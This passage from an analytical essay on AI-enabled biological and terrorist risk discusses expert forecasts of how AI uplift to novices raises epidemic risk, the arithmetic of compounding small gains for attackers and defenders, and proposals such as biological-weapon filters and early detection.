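The increase is probably smaller because much of the risk doesn't depend on novices' skill. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, and it covered states and trained scientists as well as lone novices. The difficulty of an attacker's other steps isn't enough to explain the smaller increase. In a simple chain, multiplying the chance of passing any one step by five multiplies the whole risk by five, however hard the other steps are.

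If a share s of the original risk comes from people whose chance of success rises fivefold, and the rest stays the same, the total risk is multiplied by

M = (1 − s) + 5s.

A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent makes M about 2.3 and s one-third. The forecasters also considered a trial in which half of the novices succeeded, ten times the 5 per cent in the comparison, and their median estimate rose to 1.3 per cent. With ten in place of five, the formula gives a share of about 37 per cent. The two shares are close, although the institute did not ask anyone for this share and the medians may come from different people.

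Forecasters may also have doubted that success with harmless tasks in a well-equipped laboratory would carry over to a real attack, or thought that newly capable novices would fail more often at later steps. In either case, the total risk could double while the risk from lone novices rises much more. If lone novices account for all of that third, the risk from them rises fivefold.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey by the same institute, reported a larger increase. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached several milestones, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys had different panels, and the earlier question combined several abilities, which may explain the seemingly odd result that good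 answers to written questions worried experts more than novices' success in a laboratory did.

The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. After seeing the 2025 results, they predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, so these predictions could be too low.

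### Small gains and better defences

Risk can grow without a dramatic uplift at any one step. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke judge that AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely terrorist uses, such as propaganda and planning. But they argue that small efficiencies can compound into large effects over time. They compare AI with the internet, which extremists adopted gradually, starting with static websites, and now rely on for much of their recruitment.

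Small gains along the risk chain could multiply within a single attack. Raising each of five probabilities by a fifth multiplies the expected number of successes by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, though no single change would look large in a trial. This works only while every step has room to improve, since more information doesn't help someone who already has all they need.

Gains don't always accumulate over time either. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the Islamic State's vehicle bombs became more lethal through years of trial and error, then got worse in 2017 as the group lost its skilled engineers in the battle of Mosul. Most lone attackers carry out one attack and have no colleagues who could learn from it. Lasting improvement among them would have to come mainly from better AI models, which every later user can share.

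Small gains compound for defenders too. In the first table, cutting each of the five probabilities in the last column by a quarter would reduce expected successes from 12 to about three, the figure without AI. To get the same result through detection alone, defenders would have to stop nine in ten of the remaining plots instead of six in ten.

Amodei wants AI companies to block help with biological weapons, governments to require precautions, and societies to invest in early detection, cleaner air and faster vaccines. These investments would reduce deaths even if an attack succeeded, but he expects only limited help from them because he thinks attackers have the advantage in biology. Filters for biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, and he fears that competitors will remove theirs to save money.

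SaferAI's models hold defences constant, so they leave out such improvements and could overestimate future risk. But SaferAI expects small operators of critical infrastructure to adopt new AI tools later than attackers do. If the 1,000 people in the first table were a yearly figure, defences that fully cancelled the effect of AI but arrived two years late would still allow about 18 more successful attacks.
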